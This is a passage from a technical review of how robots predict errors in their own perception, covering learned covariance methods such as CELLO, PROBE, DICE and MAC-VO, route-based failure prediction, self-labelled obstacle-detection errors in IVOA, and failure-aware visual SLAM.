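The direction of the error also matters. In one simulation, a robot with a laser scanner moved along a corridor. The scanner detected the side walls but not the ends, so it measured sideways motion well and forward motion badly. With a fixed covariance, the filter underestimated the uncertainty in the robot's position along the corridor and greatly overestimated it across the corridor.

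Many estimators can also calculate a covariance from their own equations. This is usually the Cramér–Rao bound, the smallest error that any unbiased method could achieve with the same measurements. Rabiee and Biswas call the bound weak because the calculation assumes that the system has matched every point correctly between images. When a person walks through the view and the odometry treats their movement as the robot's, the real error can be many times larger than the bound.

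### CELLO: averaging the errors of similar images

CELLO predicts a new covariance for every measurement. Vega-Brown and colleagues flew a drone in a room where a motion-capture system tracked its true movement. For each pair of successive images, they recorded the error e in the motion estimated from the camera, and a list φ of 18 numbers describing the images' contrast and structure and how well the two images lined up.

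For a new pair of images, CELLO looks up past pairs with similar numbers and averages their errors:

R̂ = Σ kᵢ eᵢeᵢᵀ / Σ kᵢ.

The weight kᵢ is 1 for a past pair with identical numbers and falls to 0 at a set distance. For motion in one direction, eᵢeᵢᵀ is the squared error. If three similar pairs had errors of 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3 m and weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the predicted variance is 0.041 m² and the standard deviation is about 0.20 m.

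The difficult part is deciding what counts as similar, since a difference in brightness and a difference in contrast have no common scale. CELLO learns a scale for each number by minimising the Gaussian negative log likelihood of the recorded errors. Apart from a constant, this loss is

½ Σ (ln |R̂ᵢ| + eᵢᵀ R̂ᵢ⁻¹ eᵢ),

where |R̂ᵢ| is the determinant, a measure of the covariance's overall size. In one direction, each term becomes ½ (ln σ² + e²/σ²), where σ is the predicted standard deviation. The first part grows with σ, so it penalises predictions that are too cautious. The second part grows as σ shrinks, so it penalises overconfidence. The table shows the balance when the actual error is 0.20 m.

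| Predicted σ | Size term, ½ ln σ² | Error term, ½ e²/σ² | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 m | −3.00 | 8.00 | 5.00 |
| 0.20 m | −1.61 | 0.50 | −1.11 |
| 0.80 m | −0.22 | 0.03 | −0.19 |

Over many measurements with the same σ, the loss is lowest when σ² equals the average squared error. Predicting a quarter of the true error raises the loss much more than predicting four times the true error. For each image, training needs only the single error that occurred, not a "correct" covariance, which nobody could measure. To prevent overfitting, CELLO leaves each measurement's own error out of the average when it predicts that measurement's covariance.

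Just under ten minutes of flight gave about 10,000 examples, and training took a few minutes on a desktop computer. For the worst images, CELLO predicted covariances orders of magnitude larger than usual, so the filter gave those images almost no weight without a separate test for outliers. Vega-Brown and colleagues report that the filter estimated position and velocity more accurately with CELLO than with fixed covariances for flight conditions they had labelled by hand, but they show this in plots, without an overall figure. In the simulated corridor, CELLO's covariances stretched along the corridor whichever way the robot faced, although CELLO's inputs did not include the robot's orientation.

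CELLO needs the robot's true motion for training, which usually means a room full of tracking cameras. Rabiee and Biswas criticise it for leaving open how a robot would collect such data. A follow-up paper, *CELLO-EM* (Vega-Brown and Roy, 2013), had already offered a way to learn the covariances without ground truth, demonstrated with a laser scanner and a depth camera. A thesis by Vega-Brown also applies CELLO to visual odometry and reports better estimates than with either a fixed covariance or models carefully tuned for the specific sensor.

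### PROBE: weighting individual features

A passing car usually covers only part of the image, so the rest may still be usable. *PROBE* (Peretroukhin, Clement and colleagues, 2017), a method first presented in 2015, therefore weighted each image feature separately. It estimated a vehicle's motion from a stereo camera and took its rotation from a gyroscope.

The true positions of thousands of image features are hard to measure, so PROBE rates features by their effect on the motion estimate. It processes a training drive several times, each time with a subset of the features, and compares the estimated motion with the true motion. It then assigns the resulting error to every feature in the subset. A good feature on a building can therefore be assigned a high error when it shares a subset with features on a moving car, but over repeated runs, features like those on the car should receive high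 errors more consistently.

PROBE describes each feature by the texture and blur around it, the coarse and fine detail in the image, the vehicle's rotation and acceleration, and whether the feature's surroundings move differently from the wider scene. For a new feature, it finds the K most similar ones from training and computes

β = (average error of those K features / average error of all training features)^γ,

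then multiplies the feature's covariance by β. The researchers choose γ by trying a range of values on the training data. With γ = 5, for instance, features whose neighbours had 1.5 times the average error would get a covariance 7.6 times as large, and so about an eighth of the usual weight.

Scaling the covariance makes sense only if a bad feature is noisy rather than wrong in a consistent direction. Peretroukhin and colleagues checked this for blur by filming a checkerboard with a slow camera and a fast one fixed to the same bar. In the slow camera's blurred images, the measured corner positions were more scattered but still centred on the right place.

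The main tests used ten drives from KITTI, a public collection of recordings from a car. The baseline was RANSAC, a standard method that fits the motion to small random samples of features, keeps the fit that matches the most features and discards the features that don't match it. PROBE had a lower average position error than ordinary RANSAC on six drives and a higher one on four. When PROBE was compared with a stricter version of RANSAC, each method had the lower error on five drives.

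PROBE's largest gains came in difficult traffic. On a 234 m city drive with many pedestrians and sudden changes of light, it reduced the error at the end of the drive from 30.3 m to 12.8 m. On a 668 m residential drive, the final error fell from 12.2 m to 4.6 m. For the residential drive, the researchers chose a model trained on a city street because the city recording had more moving vehicles like those in the test. A robot on a new street could not make that choice in advance. PROBE also had an extra step that used the gyroscope to remove gross mismatches, so the learned weights may not account for all of the improvement.

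The method can learn from very little ground truth. Indoors, the researchers trained it on a 32 m path, knowing only that the path ended where it began. On a second run of 33 m, the final error was 0.62 m, compared with 0.85 m for ordinary RANSAC and 0.74 m for the stricter version of RANSAC. A successor, *PROBE-GK*, can learn from sample images whether or not the camera's motion is known.

### DICE: a network replaces the hand-made features

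CELLO and PROBE can detect a cause of error only if it affects the numbers their designers chose. Liu, Ok and colleagues (2018) removed this limit in *Deep Inference for Covariance Estimation* with DICE, a neural network that predicts the covariance directly from a small greyscale image (48 × 64 pixels). DICE uses the same Gaussian loss as CELLO, and Vega-Brown and Nicholas Roy worked on both methods.

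DICE predicts the factors of the covariance R = L D Lᵀ, where L is a triangular matrix with ones on its diagonal and D is a diagonal matrix whose entries are exponentials. Because exponentials are always positive, any output of the network gives a valid covariance. Without this constraint, the predicted matrix could imply a negative variance in some direction.

Liu and colleagues trained DICE on about 42,500 image pairs from a room with motion capture. They focused on two causes of odometry failure: blank walls and people walking through the view. To test whether better covariances led to better paths, they gave an optimiser the odometry and the exact displacement between the start and end of each run. The optimiser used the covariances to distribute the correction for accumulated error along the path. A good predicted covariance puts most of the correction where the odometry went wrong.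 With a constant covariance, the correction is spread evenly, which distorts the stretches that were already accurate. The table gives the average position error after this correction.

| Source of the covariance | Person seen in training | Blank walls | New person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.57 m | 0.74 m | 0.70 m |
| Cramér–Rao bound | 0.59 m | 0.77 m | 0.67 m |
| CELLO | 0.37 m | 0.50 m | 0.45 m |
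| DICE | 0.25 m | 0.50 m | 0.39 m |

DICE beat CELLO when people crossed the view but only matched it on blank walls, which simple image statistics already identify well. Overall, the Cramér–Rao bound was no better than a constant. When people were present, it had by far the worst likelihood scores because it greatly underestimated the errors.

The test needed the exact displacement, because with odometry alone the optimiser would have left the path unchanged, however good the covariances. The gain was also limited to position. For orientation, where the odometry was already accurate, the constant covariance often did best, and it beat DICE by 3.3 degrees on the blank walls.

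There is only weak evidence that DICE works in new places. The test with a new person took place in the same room as the training data. Liu and colleagues also tested DICE on a public recording from a different room, after training it further on 400 samples from that recording. It again had the best likelihood score, but the score covers the whole recording, including those 400 samples. The result therefore shows that DICE can adapt to a new room when it is trained on some data from that room, including ground truth.

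The case for predicted covariances grew stronger as neural networks began to replace geometric odometry. Russell and Reale (2019) warn in *Multivariate Uncertainty in Deep Learning* that a fixed covariance is especially risky for a deep network because its workings are hard to inspect.

### Predictors tied to a place

Delivery robots and self-driving cars often travel the same route many times, so they can also use past trips to predict errors. In *Know Your Limits* (2015), Churchill, Tong and colleagues did this for a navigation method called teach and repeat. A person drives the robot along a route once while it stores images with recognisable landmarks. Later, the robot finds its position on the route by matching its current view to the stored images. If it moves too far to one side, for example to avoid an obstacle, the views no longer match and it gets lost.

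Churchill and colleagues wanted the map to include how far the robot could safely stray at each point. They taught the robot a 110 m route in central Oxford, then drove the route again, turning off to the side every metre or two until localisation failed. They trained a Gaussian process on these trials to predict the share of stored landmarks that the robot would recognise. Its inputs were the distance along the route, the sideways distance from it and the curvature of the path. The model predicts localisation failure, with high uncertainty, where it has no data nearby.

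In an open area, the robot could stray several metres from the route before getting lost, but next to one wall it got lost less than a metre away. On six further runs totalling 6,329 frames, localisation worked on 95.5% of the frames where the model predicted success (precision), and the model predicted success on 99.3% of the frames where localisation worked (recall). The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 97.4%.

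The F1 score is hard to interpret because success is the outcome being predicted. A model that always predicted success would have perfect recall, and its precision would equal the share of frames on which localisation worked, which Churchill and colleagues don't report. On the worst of the six runs, at 90.5%, the robot cut corners and so faced a different direction from the taught route, while the model assumed that it always faced along the path.

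A newly taught route has no such trials to learn from. In *Off the Beaten Track*, Dequaire, Tong and colleagues (2016) therefore replaced distance along the route with a description of the stored image, based on which of 1,310 typical visual patterns it contained. The model could then predict that a low-contrast view would be hard to match, even on a route the robot had driven only once.

The researchers taught a robot two routes in an Oxford park, about 100 m and 70 m long, and repeated each one seven times at distances of up to a metre to the side of the original path. They counted at least 25 matched landmarks as a success.

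| Training data | Test data | Description of the place | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | Other runs on route A | Distance along the route | 0.939 |
| Route A | Other runs on route A | Appearance | 0.949 |
| Route A | Route B | Appearance | 0.915 |
| Route B | Route A | Appearance | 0.799 |

On a familiar route, predictions based on appearance were as good as those based on location. They also transferred to another part of the same park, but less well when trained on the shorter route, where changeable weather had disrupted the training runs. Some mistakes occurred because the predictions used only the stored image. One stored image had 102 well-spread landmarks, but on later runs new shadows and a different colour of grass made the robot lose its position there. Another had only about 40 landmarks, in poor contrast, but most were on the skyline and continued to match.

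### Remembering a detector's mistakes

In *Learn from experience* (2017), Gurău, Rao and colleagues applied the same idea to a pedestrian detector on a car. At each spot on a route, the car counts how often the detector was right on earlier visits, treating both false detections and missed pedestrians as errors. If k of n past results were correct, the detector's success rate there has the probability distribution Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k), which narrows as n grows.

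The car should hand over to the driver when the success rate at a spot is too likely to be below a chosen threshold, say 60%. That probability is 12% for a spot with eight correct results out of ten, and 30% for a spot with seven out of ten. If a needless handover is as bad as wrongly driving on, the cut-off is 50% and the car drives on at both spots. If wrongly driving on is three times as bad, the cut-off falls to 25% and the car hands over only at the second spot.

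In an unvisited place, n is zero and every success rate is equally likely, so the probability that the rate is below 60% is 60%. If both kinds of error are weighted equally, the car would hand over at every new spot, even on an empty, well-lit road. Lowering the threshold from 60% to below 50% would make it drive on at every new spot. In both cases, the decision depends only on the settings.

Gurău and colleagues drove one route in Milton Keynes, England, eight times over six months, collecting 60 km of recordings. A laser-based pedestrian detector provided self-supervised labels. They compared two ways of choosing past results. One used all results from nearby, according to GPS, and the other used only those from nearby images that matched the current view, so that a dark evening would be compared with other dark evenings.

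Matching the view reduced the share of wrong decisions to drive on from 18.4% to 15.9%, and the share of needless handovers from 19.1% to 17.3%, when both versions drove half the route autonomously with the older of two pedestrian detectors. The benefit was smaller for a newer neural-network detector, perhaps because changes in light affected it less.

Predicting from location alone could be worse than making no prediction. With the older detector, a 60% threshold and both kinds of mistake weighted equally, it was wrong on 52.8% of frames, with 51.4% needless handovers and 1.4% wrong decisions to drive on. The published figures imply that always driving on would have been wrong on only 43.4%. The version that also matched the view was wrong on 40.0%. Other thresholds gave better results, and the researchers report that both versions could beat always driving on or always handing over.

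These tests don't measure what location adds to appearance, because Gurău and colleagues did not test a version that used appearance alone. The closest evidence comes from Dequaire and colleagues, who found that replacing location with appearance did not worsen performance on a familiar route. Location has two practical advantages. It can capture a specific object that causes errors, such as a bicycle rack in Milton Keynes that the detector repeatedly mistook for a pedestrian. And when the predictor uses location alone, the car can plan its handovers before setting off. Planning ahead matters because drivers can need 15 seconds to take control and 40 to stabilise the car, according to research that Gurău and colleagues cite. Their own predictions were too erratic for this use, since at one setting the decision changed every metre of road on average.

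### Covariance learned inside the odometry network

More recent work builds the covariance into the odometry system. *MAC-VO* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a stereo camera and a neural network that tracks points between images. The same network predicts how many pixels off each match is likely to be, and the system derives the covariance from these predictions, without a separate failure predictor. Training again uses the Gaussian loss, applied here to errors in the image.

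Other learned systems, such as DROID-SLAM, also weight their matches, but those weights only rank the matches relative to each other. A weight of 0.5 has no fixed meaning in pixels or metres. Qiu and colleagues call their covariances "metrics-aware" because they are in real units. They can therefore be compared between a small room and a street, or with the covariance of another sensor.

MAC-VO uses the predicted errors twice. It first discards points whose uncertainty is more than 1.5 times the median for the image. On one KITTI recording, this removed every point on a moving vehicle, although nobody had programmed the system to look for vehicles. It then converts the uncertainty of the remaining points from pixels to a three-dimensional covariance in metres. An error in depth moves a point along the camera's line of sight, so it also shifts the point sideways unless the point is in the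 centre of the image. If a point lies half a metre to the right for every metre ahead, a depth error of 0.4 m shifts it 0.2 m sideways. MAC-VO includes this link, while DROID-SLAM treats errors in different directions as independent. Qiu and colleagues found that including the link made the motion estimates more accurate.

All the tests used the same settings and the same covariance model, which was trained only on synthetic images. The table gives average errors on EuRoC, a set of real recordings from a small drone flying indoors.

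| System | Position error per frame | Rotation error per frame |
|---|---|---|
| ORB-SLAM3 | 9.2 mm | 0.187° |
| DPVO | 2.7 mm | 0.044° |
| DROID-SLAM | 2.4 mm | 0.059° |
| MAC-VO | 2.4 mm | 0.040° |

MAC-VO matched DROID-SLAM's position error and had an 8% lower rotation error than DPVO, the next best. MAC-VO optimised over only two frames at a time, whereas DROID-SLAM also corrects its whole path afterwards. ORB-SLAM3 lost track on every sequence in a set of difficult synthetic recordings with poor light and frequent moves between indoors and outdoors. These comparisons test complete systems that match points differently, so they cannot show how much of the improvement came from the covariances.

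Fei and colleagues tested the covariances more directly in 2026. They combined MAC-VO with an IMU and calculated a covariance for each estimated camera motion by adding up the information from all the matched points. This resembles the Cramér–Rao calculation that did badly in the tests of DICE, but it uses a learned covariance for each point. They grouped the motion estimates from EuRoC by predicted error and compared each group's prediction with its average actual error. The two agreed closely, which is good evidence of calibration on unfamiliar data, since the visual model had been trained only on synthetic images.

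The IMU model did not transfer as easily. Its covariances tended to be too small on EuRoC flights that were missing from its training data, probably because the Gaussian loss matches the predicted covariance to the errors on the training data. A network that also learns to correct the IMU's readings makes smaller errors there than on new flights. Fei and colleagues reduced the problem by training the whole model on one part of the training data, then freezing the corrections and adjusting only the covariances on the other part. The predicted and actual errors then agreed well on the unseen flights, but these came from the same dataset, with the same drone and IMU.

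The researchers used the combined system for initialisation, when a robot has to work out its velocity and the direction of gravity without an earlier estimate. It succeeded 99.9% of the time on EuRoC, with about 60% less error in gravity and 42% less in velocity than the best competitor. On difficult recordings from a second dataset, VBR, it succeeded 80% of the time, while VINS-Mono, which uses a fixed error of 1.5 pixels, succeeded less than 10% of the time. Part of that gap may come from MAC-VO's learned matching and second camera, since VINS-Mono uses only one camera.

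## Robots that label their own obstacle-detection errors, 2017–2023

A failure predictor learns from recorded errors, and identifying those errors requires correct answers for comparison. ALERT's correct answers came from images that people had labelled, and CELLO's came from a room full of tracking cameras. Neither source is easy to extend to new places. Rabiee and Biswas point out in their 2023 paper that a predictor trained on hand-labelled errors will be accurate only in environments that somebody has labelled.

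Hand-labelling also becomes less efficient as vision systems improve. If a detector misses one car in a thousand, a person has to check about 100,000 cars to find 100 misses. Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Failing to Learn*, expected this checking to become unmanageable for fleets of self-driving cars, each with several cameras taking tens of images a second.

Labelled failures are still scarce in other parts of robotics. In research on robot arms, *Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning* (2026) describes detailed failure labels as expensive, and *Guardian* (2025) addresses the shortage by generating more than 36,000 examples automatically. *iTeach* (2024) still relies on a person to label mistakes but reduces the work. The person wears a headset that overlays the robot's segmentation on the scene and walks beside the robot. When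 they see a mistake, they rearrange the objects while the robot films, then label only the last frame, using eye gaze and voice.

Some robots labelled their own errors before 2019. Daftry and colleagues used a stereo camera to check their drone's single camera, and Gurău and colleagues used a laser scanner to check a pedestrian detector. Rabiee and Biswas then turned the practice into a general method and stated its assumptions.

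### Two ways to get labels without people

One way is to compare the perception system with a better reference. If x̂ is the system's estimate and x̂′ is the reference's, the recorded error is

δ ≈ x̂ − x̂′.

This assumes the reference is almost exactly right. The reference can be an expensive sensor that only a few robots in a fleet need to carry, because the others can use the trained predictor. It can also be a program too slow to run during the drive. Rabiee and Biswas suggest structure from motion, which reconstructs a scene in 3D from many overlapping images, or a neural radiance field, a network that learns a scene's shape and appearance from images.

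The other way needs no second sensor, because the robot compares its estimates over time. Suppose it is driving towards a pillar. From everything it has seen so far, it calculates that the pillar was 6.0 m ahead one second ago. It has since moved 1.0 m, so the pillar should now be 5.0 m ahead. If the newest estimate is 5.4 m, the recorded error is 0.4 m. In general,

δ(t) ≈ x̂(t) − H[x̂(s | t)],

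where x̂(t) is the new estimate, x̂(s | t) is the estimate for an earlier time s, revised with all the data up to time t, and H carries that revised estimate forward from s to t.

This method assumes that estimates improve as the robot collects more views and that the robot can account for anything that has moved in the meantime. If the pillar were a pedestrian who had stepped 0.4 m away, the robot would record an error of 0.4 m for a correct measurement. Rabiee and Biswas use the method for image features in visual SLAM and also check the estimated camera motion against a laser scanner.

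With either method, the robot can collect useful examples without crashing. A moving shadow may regularly cause small errors that do no harm while the rest of the image is good. A predictor that learns from these errors can warn the robot when the shadow fills most of the view.

### When the reference is wrong

If the reference has an error δ′ of its own, the robot records δ − δ′ instead of δ. The table shows three cases in which the true distance is 3 m.

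| Stereo estimate | Reference | Actual stereo error | Recorded error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 3 m | −1 m | −1 m |
| 2 m | 2 m | −1 m | 0 m |
| 3 m | 5 m | 0 m | −2 m |

In the second row, both estimates contain the same mistake, so the predictor learns that the scene is safe. In the third, only the reference is wrong, so the predictor learns to warn about a scene that the stereo camera measures correctly. Random noise in the reference causes smaller problems. If the stereo error has a standard deviation of 0.30 m and the reference has independent noise of 0.10 m, the recorded errors have a standard deviation of about 0.32 m. If the reference is as noisy as the stereo camera, this rises to 0.42 m, and the predictor will overestimate the stereo error.

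Shared mistakes are a particular risk when a slower program processes the same images, because glare and blank walls can cause errors in both programs. Comparing estimates over time can also miss these mistakes. The reflection of a stationary object in a flat puddle keeps the same apparent position below the ground as the robot moves, so earlier and later estimates can agree even though all of them are wrong.

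A sensor that works differently from a camera is less likely to share its mistakes, but shiny surfaces cause errors in many sensors. *Mirror3D* (2021) found large errors on mirrors in the depth-camera data that several popular datasets treat as ground truth. Loetscher, Baumann and colleagues (2023) measured a significant drop in laser scanners' ranging performance on poorly reflecting surfaces. Kim and Paek (2025), in *LiDAR Reflection Recovery via Shadow Boxing*, still describe telling real objects from their mirror images as a challenge.

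*Mind the Gap* (Schilling, Gutsche and colleagues, 2020) reports that a laser scanner more often returns no measurement than a badly wrong one, and lists puddles, windows, car paint and dark objects among the surfaces where readings go missing. A missing reading doesn't add a false label to the training data, but it hides any error the camera makes there, and some of these surfaces are also hard for cameras. The paper also warns of possible bias in a dataset whose makers used stereo matching to filter the laser readings. Such a filter could remove the readings that reveal stereo errors, which are the readings a stereo failure predictor needs to learn from.

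### Finding missed cars from disagreements

Ramanagopal and colleagues wanted to find the cars that an object detector had missed in unlabelled driving video. They had no better reference to check the detector against, so they used its inconsistency. A detector often finds a car in one image but misses it in another that looks almost the same.

They looked for two kinds of disagreement:

- **Between cameras.** The system takes each car detected in the right image and uses the measured shift between the two images to calculate where it should appear in the left one. If the detector reported no car there, it may have missed one.
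- **Across time.** A tracking program follows each detected car into later frames. If the tracker still has a car at some position but the detector reports nothing there, the detector may have missed it.

In both cases, two boxes count as the same car if they overlap by at least 50%.

Two images can disagree even when the detector has not missed a car. The detector may have reported a car that doesn't exist, the tracker may have drifted, or something may be hiding the car from one camera. Ramanagopal and colleagues therefore trained a random forest to separate real misses from false leads. It classifies each disagreement without the image itself, using 11 numbers, such as the position and size of the suspected car and its overlap with other detections, plus the length of the track for disagreements across time.

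The labelled examples for training the forest came from a video game, whose software stores the position of every car. The researchers recorded 104 sequences containing 80,655 stereo image pairs, trained on 12 sequences and tested on the other 92. They then tested the same system on real recordings from KITTI, using its human labels only for scoring. The table gives the average precision, a measure of the area under the precision-recall curve, for three detectors on KITTI.

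| Detector | Disagreement | Every disagreement flagged | Filtered by the forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | Across time | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| SSD | Between cameras | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Faster R-CNN | Across time | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Faster R-CNN | Between cameras | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| RRC | Across time | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| RRC | Between cameras | 0.81 | 0.88 |

The third column is essentially the share of disagreements that were real misses. That share was already high for RRC, the most accurate of the three detectors, so the forest had less room to improve on it.

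The test behind the 0.94 score covers only cars that caused a disagreement, so the score does not mean that the system found 94% of the missed cars. As Ramanagopal and colleagues acknowledge, a car that the detector never finds in either camera causes no disagreement. When they added the flagged cars to the detectors' own results, the F1 score rose by 0.9 to 4.2 percentage points, to between 74% and 88%. These modest gains suggest that many misses went unflagged, though some flagged boxes may also have been badly placed.

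The two kinds of disagreement flag mostly different misses. With the RRC detector on KITTI, the system flagged 1,335 misses by comparing detections across time and 1,509 by comparing them between cameras, but only 493 were in both groups. Ramanagopal and colleagues also mapped the flagged errors from drives through Oxford and found that several intersections had about twice the error rate of others that looked similar.

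The system looks only for missed objects. Ramanagopal and colleagues left out false detections partly because test drivers notice them easily when the car brakes or swerves for no reason. Extracting the 11 or 12 numbers and running the forest took 5 ms per frame, fast enough to use while driving. But the tracker can help only after the detector has found a car at least once. If a car pulls out of a driveway and the detector finds it ten frames later, the warning may come too late. The method is therefore better suited to finding errors in recorded data than to preventing accidents.

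### IVOA: comparing stereo vision with a depth camera

A mobile robot has to avoid every obstacle, including those that no object detector has a category for. In IVOA, Rabiee and Biswas therefore predicted the errors of a stereo system that checks whether the ground is clear. As a reference, they added a Kinect, a depth camera that measures distance with its own infrared light.

The main stereo system, JPP-C, tests individual points in space instead of building a full depth map. For each point, it calculates where the point would appear in each of the two camera images. If those two spots match, there is probably a surface at that point. This is fast because the system checks only the points the robot needs to know about.

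A program checks the output of the stereo system and of the Kinect to see whether each shows clear ground within 10 cm of each grid point ahead of the robot. It then finds each point in the left camera image, cuts out the surrounding patch and gives the patch one of four labels.

| | Kinect: clear | Kinect: blocked |
|---|---|---|
| **Stereo: clear** | True negative | False negative (missed obstacle) |
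| **Stereo: blocked** | False positive (phantom obstacle) | True positive |

IVOA's labels describe the system's decision about whether the ground is blocked, which can differ from what the depth error would suggest. For example, a reflection in a shiny floor makes the measured distance too long. That would normally hide an obstacle, but here the stereo system interprets the extra depth as a hole and reports the spot as blocked. IVOA correctly labels this a phantom obstacle, while a label based only on the direction of the depth error would class it as a hidden one.

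The predictor is a neural network with AlexNet's architecture. It receives 100 × 100-pixel patches from the left camera, taken every 20 pixels across a 960 × 600 image, and estimates the probability of each of the four outcomes. Arranging these estimates by patch position produces four maps of the image, one for each outcome. Earlier predictors, such as ALERT and the one used on the drone, gave a single score for the whole image, so a robot could not use them to determine which part of the floor to avoid.

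The predictor also estimates its own uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout. It processes each patch 20 times, each time randomly switching off about half of the values entering each of the first two fully connected layers. The average of the 20 results is the prediction, and their variance measures the uncertainty. For example, the variance is low if the probability of a phantom obstacle stays near 0.8 every time, but high if it jumps between 0.2 and 0.9. After smoothing the maps, the system outputs the most likely outcome only where the variance is below a set threshold.

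A full image contains more than 1,100 overlapping patches, so a complete set of maps requires more than 20,000 passes through the network's final layers. Rabiee and Biswas processed the recordings after the drives and do not report how long the computation took. A robot could save time by checking only the patches on its intended path.

### How well IVOA predicted errors

The robot drove more than 1.4 km and recorded 120,000 frames, which yielded about 6 million patches. A person labelling one patch a second without a break would need 69 days. Clearpath Robotics' *Developing Intelligent Vision* (2019), an article by the robot's manufacturer, says that labelling them by hand would have been infeasible. But the number of patches overstates the variety of the data, because the robot moved an average of only about 1.2 cm between frames. Rabiee and Biswas assigned each drive entirely to either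 the training set or the test set.

The researchers measured overall performance by mean class accuracy. They calculated the share of correct predictions for each of the four outcomes and averaged the shares, so rare failures counted as much as common successes. Mean class accuracy was about 90% when the predictor had to classify every patch, and more than 96% when the researchers set aside the 30% of patches with the highest uncertainty.

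A predictor that always recognised obstacles but never expected the stereo system to fail would score 50%, because it would be right on both kinds of correct outcome and wrong on both kinds of failure. The published average therefore implies a minimum accuracy on failures, since an overall average of 90% requires an average of at least 80% on the two kinds of failure, even with perfect accuracy on the correct outcomes. Like AUROC, mean class accuracy does not measure what share of the warnings were false.

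The share of patches set aside was roughly the same for all four outcomes, so the gain from setting them aside did not come from discarding one difficult category. But a robot still has to decide what to do about the 30% of patches without a prediction. If it treats them all as dangerous, it may not find a path it can take.

Even when IVOA did not predict a failure, it still detected that there was an obstacle. A robot could combine this prediction with the stereo system's output, which it already has by then. Suppose the predicted probabilities are 0.1 for a phantom obstacle, 0.2 for a missed one, 0.4 for a correctly detected one and 0.3 for correctly identified clear ground. If the stereo system reports clear ground, only the second and fourth outcomes remain possible, and the probability of a hidden obstacle is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 40%. IVOA outputs the most probable of the four outcomes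 without using the stereo output, so here it would predict a correctly detected obstacle, even though the stereo output rules that out.

### A second stereo system

Rabiee and Biswas also trained a predictor for ELAS, a stereo method that matches every pixel and builds a full 3D reconstruction. In the scene with the shiny tile floor, both methods mistook a reflection for a hole, but only JPP-C missed a wall without texture. The predictors forecast both errors for JPP-C and only the reflection error for ELAS. This is good evidence that each predictor had learned the weaknesses of its own stereo system, because a general measure of image quality would have given the wall the same score for both.

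Rabiee and Biswas give no accuracy figures for the ELAS predictor, so the evidence is limited to that scene. The experiment does show that automatic labeling lets engineers run a new stereo system on a robot's stored camera and depth images and get new labels without driving the robot again.

### Grouping the causes of errors

A failure predictor can also help engineers find out why their vision system fails. Rabiee and Biswas selected the half of the predicted failures in the test data that the predictor was most confident about. For each of these image patches, they extracted 256 numbers from the predictor's second-to-last layer, which should be similar for patches that look risky for similar reasons. They plotted the patches in two dimensions, judged that they formed two groups, and divided them using k-means, a standard clustering method.

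One group contained reflections and glare, a cause of errors that engineers could easily have predicted. The other contained dark stripes along the bottom of walls, a much less obvious cause. The network had been given no information about either cause.

The method is better at finding common causes than at listing every cause. It can group only the failures that the predictor catches, and discarding the less confident half may remove unusual ones. K-means also sorts every patch into one of only two groups, so a rarer cause, such as a blank wall, cannot have its own. In 2023, Rabiee and Biswas presented the same two groups and left a quantitative test for future work, which would require labeling the causes by hand and checking how well the groups match them.

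### Limits of the IVOA study

The Kinect restricted where the robot could collect labels. Sunlight interferes with its infrared camera, so the researchers used it only indoors, or outdoors when there was little sun. They do not say which model they used. *Kinect v2 for Mobile Robot Navigation* (Fankhauser, Bloesch and colleagues, 2015) describes the original Kinect as unsuitable for outdoor use and measures how well its successor performed.

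| Conditions for the Kinect v2 | Noise at 1.0 m | Noise at 2.8 m |
|---|---|---|
| Indoors | 1.4 mm | 2.5 mm |
| Overcast | 3.2 mm | 7.6 mm |
| Direct sunlight | 22 mm | No data |

The surface was angled 45° to the sensor at 1.0 m and 10° at 2.8 m. For a check with a radius of 10 cm, the noise under an overcast sky is negligible. In direct sunlight, the main problem is missing data. Fankhauser and colleagues got essentially no measurements beyond 1.9 m, and only 73% of the readings at 1.0 m were valid. Strong sun also causes glare and hard shadows, which had triggered many of the forest drone's alarms. The training data therefore left out conditions in which a camera is especially likely to fail, although the robot could still drive in them later.

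Missing readings can also affect the labels on wet ground and glass. If the Kinect returns nothing for a spot, the labelling program can skip it, treat it as clear or treat it as blocked. Rabiee and Biswas do not say which it does. If it treats gaps as clear, it will label a glass door with no readings as safe ground, and when the stereo system correctly detects the door, it will label that detection as a false obstacle. According to the account from Clearpath Robotics, the team used disagreements only in environments where the depth sensor was known to be more reliable. That would reduce the problem, but someone has to know in advance where the sensor is more reliable.

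Rabiee and Biswas recommend a 3D laser scanner because it has a long range and works better in varied weather. It would let a robot collect labels in sunlight, but Schilling and colleagues found that such scanners often return no reading from puddles. A robot with both sensors could use each one where the other fails.

The researchers deliberately included every type of terrain in both the training and the test drives, so the results show that the predictor works on new drives over familiar kinds of floor and pavement. They leave open how it would do on gravel or in snow, and whether its uncertainty would rise there as it should. Rabiee and Biswas argue that robots can avoid this problem by collecting new labels wherever they work, but a robot with the reference sensor has to visit each kind of place first. Sharing a predictor across a fleet also assumes that the other robots' cameras produce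 similar images, and IVOA used only one robot.

The study measured how accurately the network predicted errors, not how many collisions it prevented. A person drove the robot with a joystick, and the network's predictions did not affect the route. Rabiee and Biswas later used a depth camera to label a depth network's errors in simulation. In *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (2021), a predictor trained on depth-camera labels helps a robot choose its route.

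## Failure prediction inside visual SLAM, 2020–2026

A year after IVOA, *IV-SLAM* (Rabiee and Biswas, 2020) used a failure predictor to improve the vision software itself. It predicts which parts of an image will cause errors in visual SLAM, takes fewer features from those parts, and gives those features less influence on the robot's estimated position.

### Why equal trust in all features fails

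After a SLAM system matches features, its back end runs bundle adjustment, which jointly adjusts the camera poses and map points to minimise reprojection errors. The usual formulation assumes that every feature's error comes from the same distribution. In practice, a sharp, unique corner is easier to locate than a speck in rough asphalt that looks like many others. Some features are easy to locate but do not belong to any fixed point in the world. For example, a glint on a car's curved bodywork slides over the surface as the camera moves, and lens flare arises inside the camera.

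A robot's own shadow is especially misleading. Suppose a robot drives forward and matches 100 features, 40 on a building and 60 on its shadow. The building's features shift in the image as expected, but the shadow moves with the robot, so its features stay in the same place, as they would if the robot were standing still. More of the features therefore fit the wrong conclusion that the robot has not moved.

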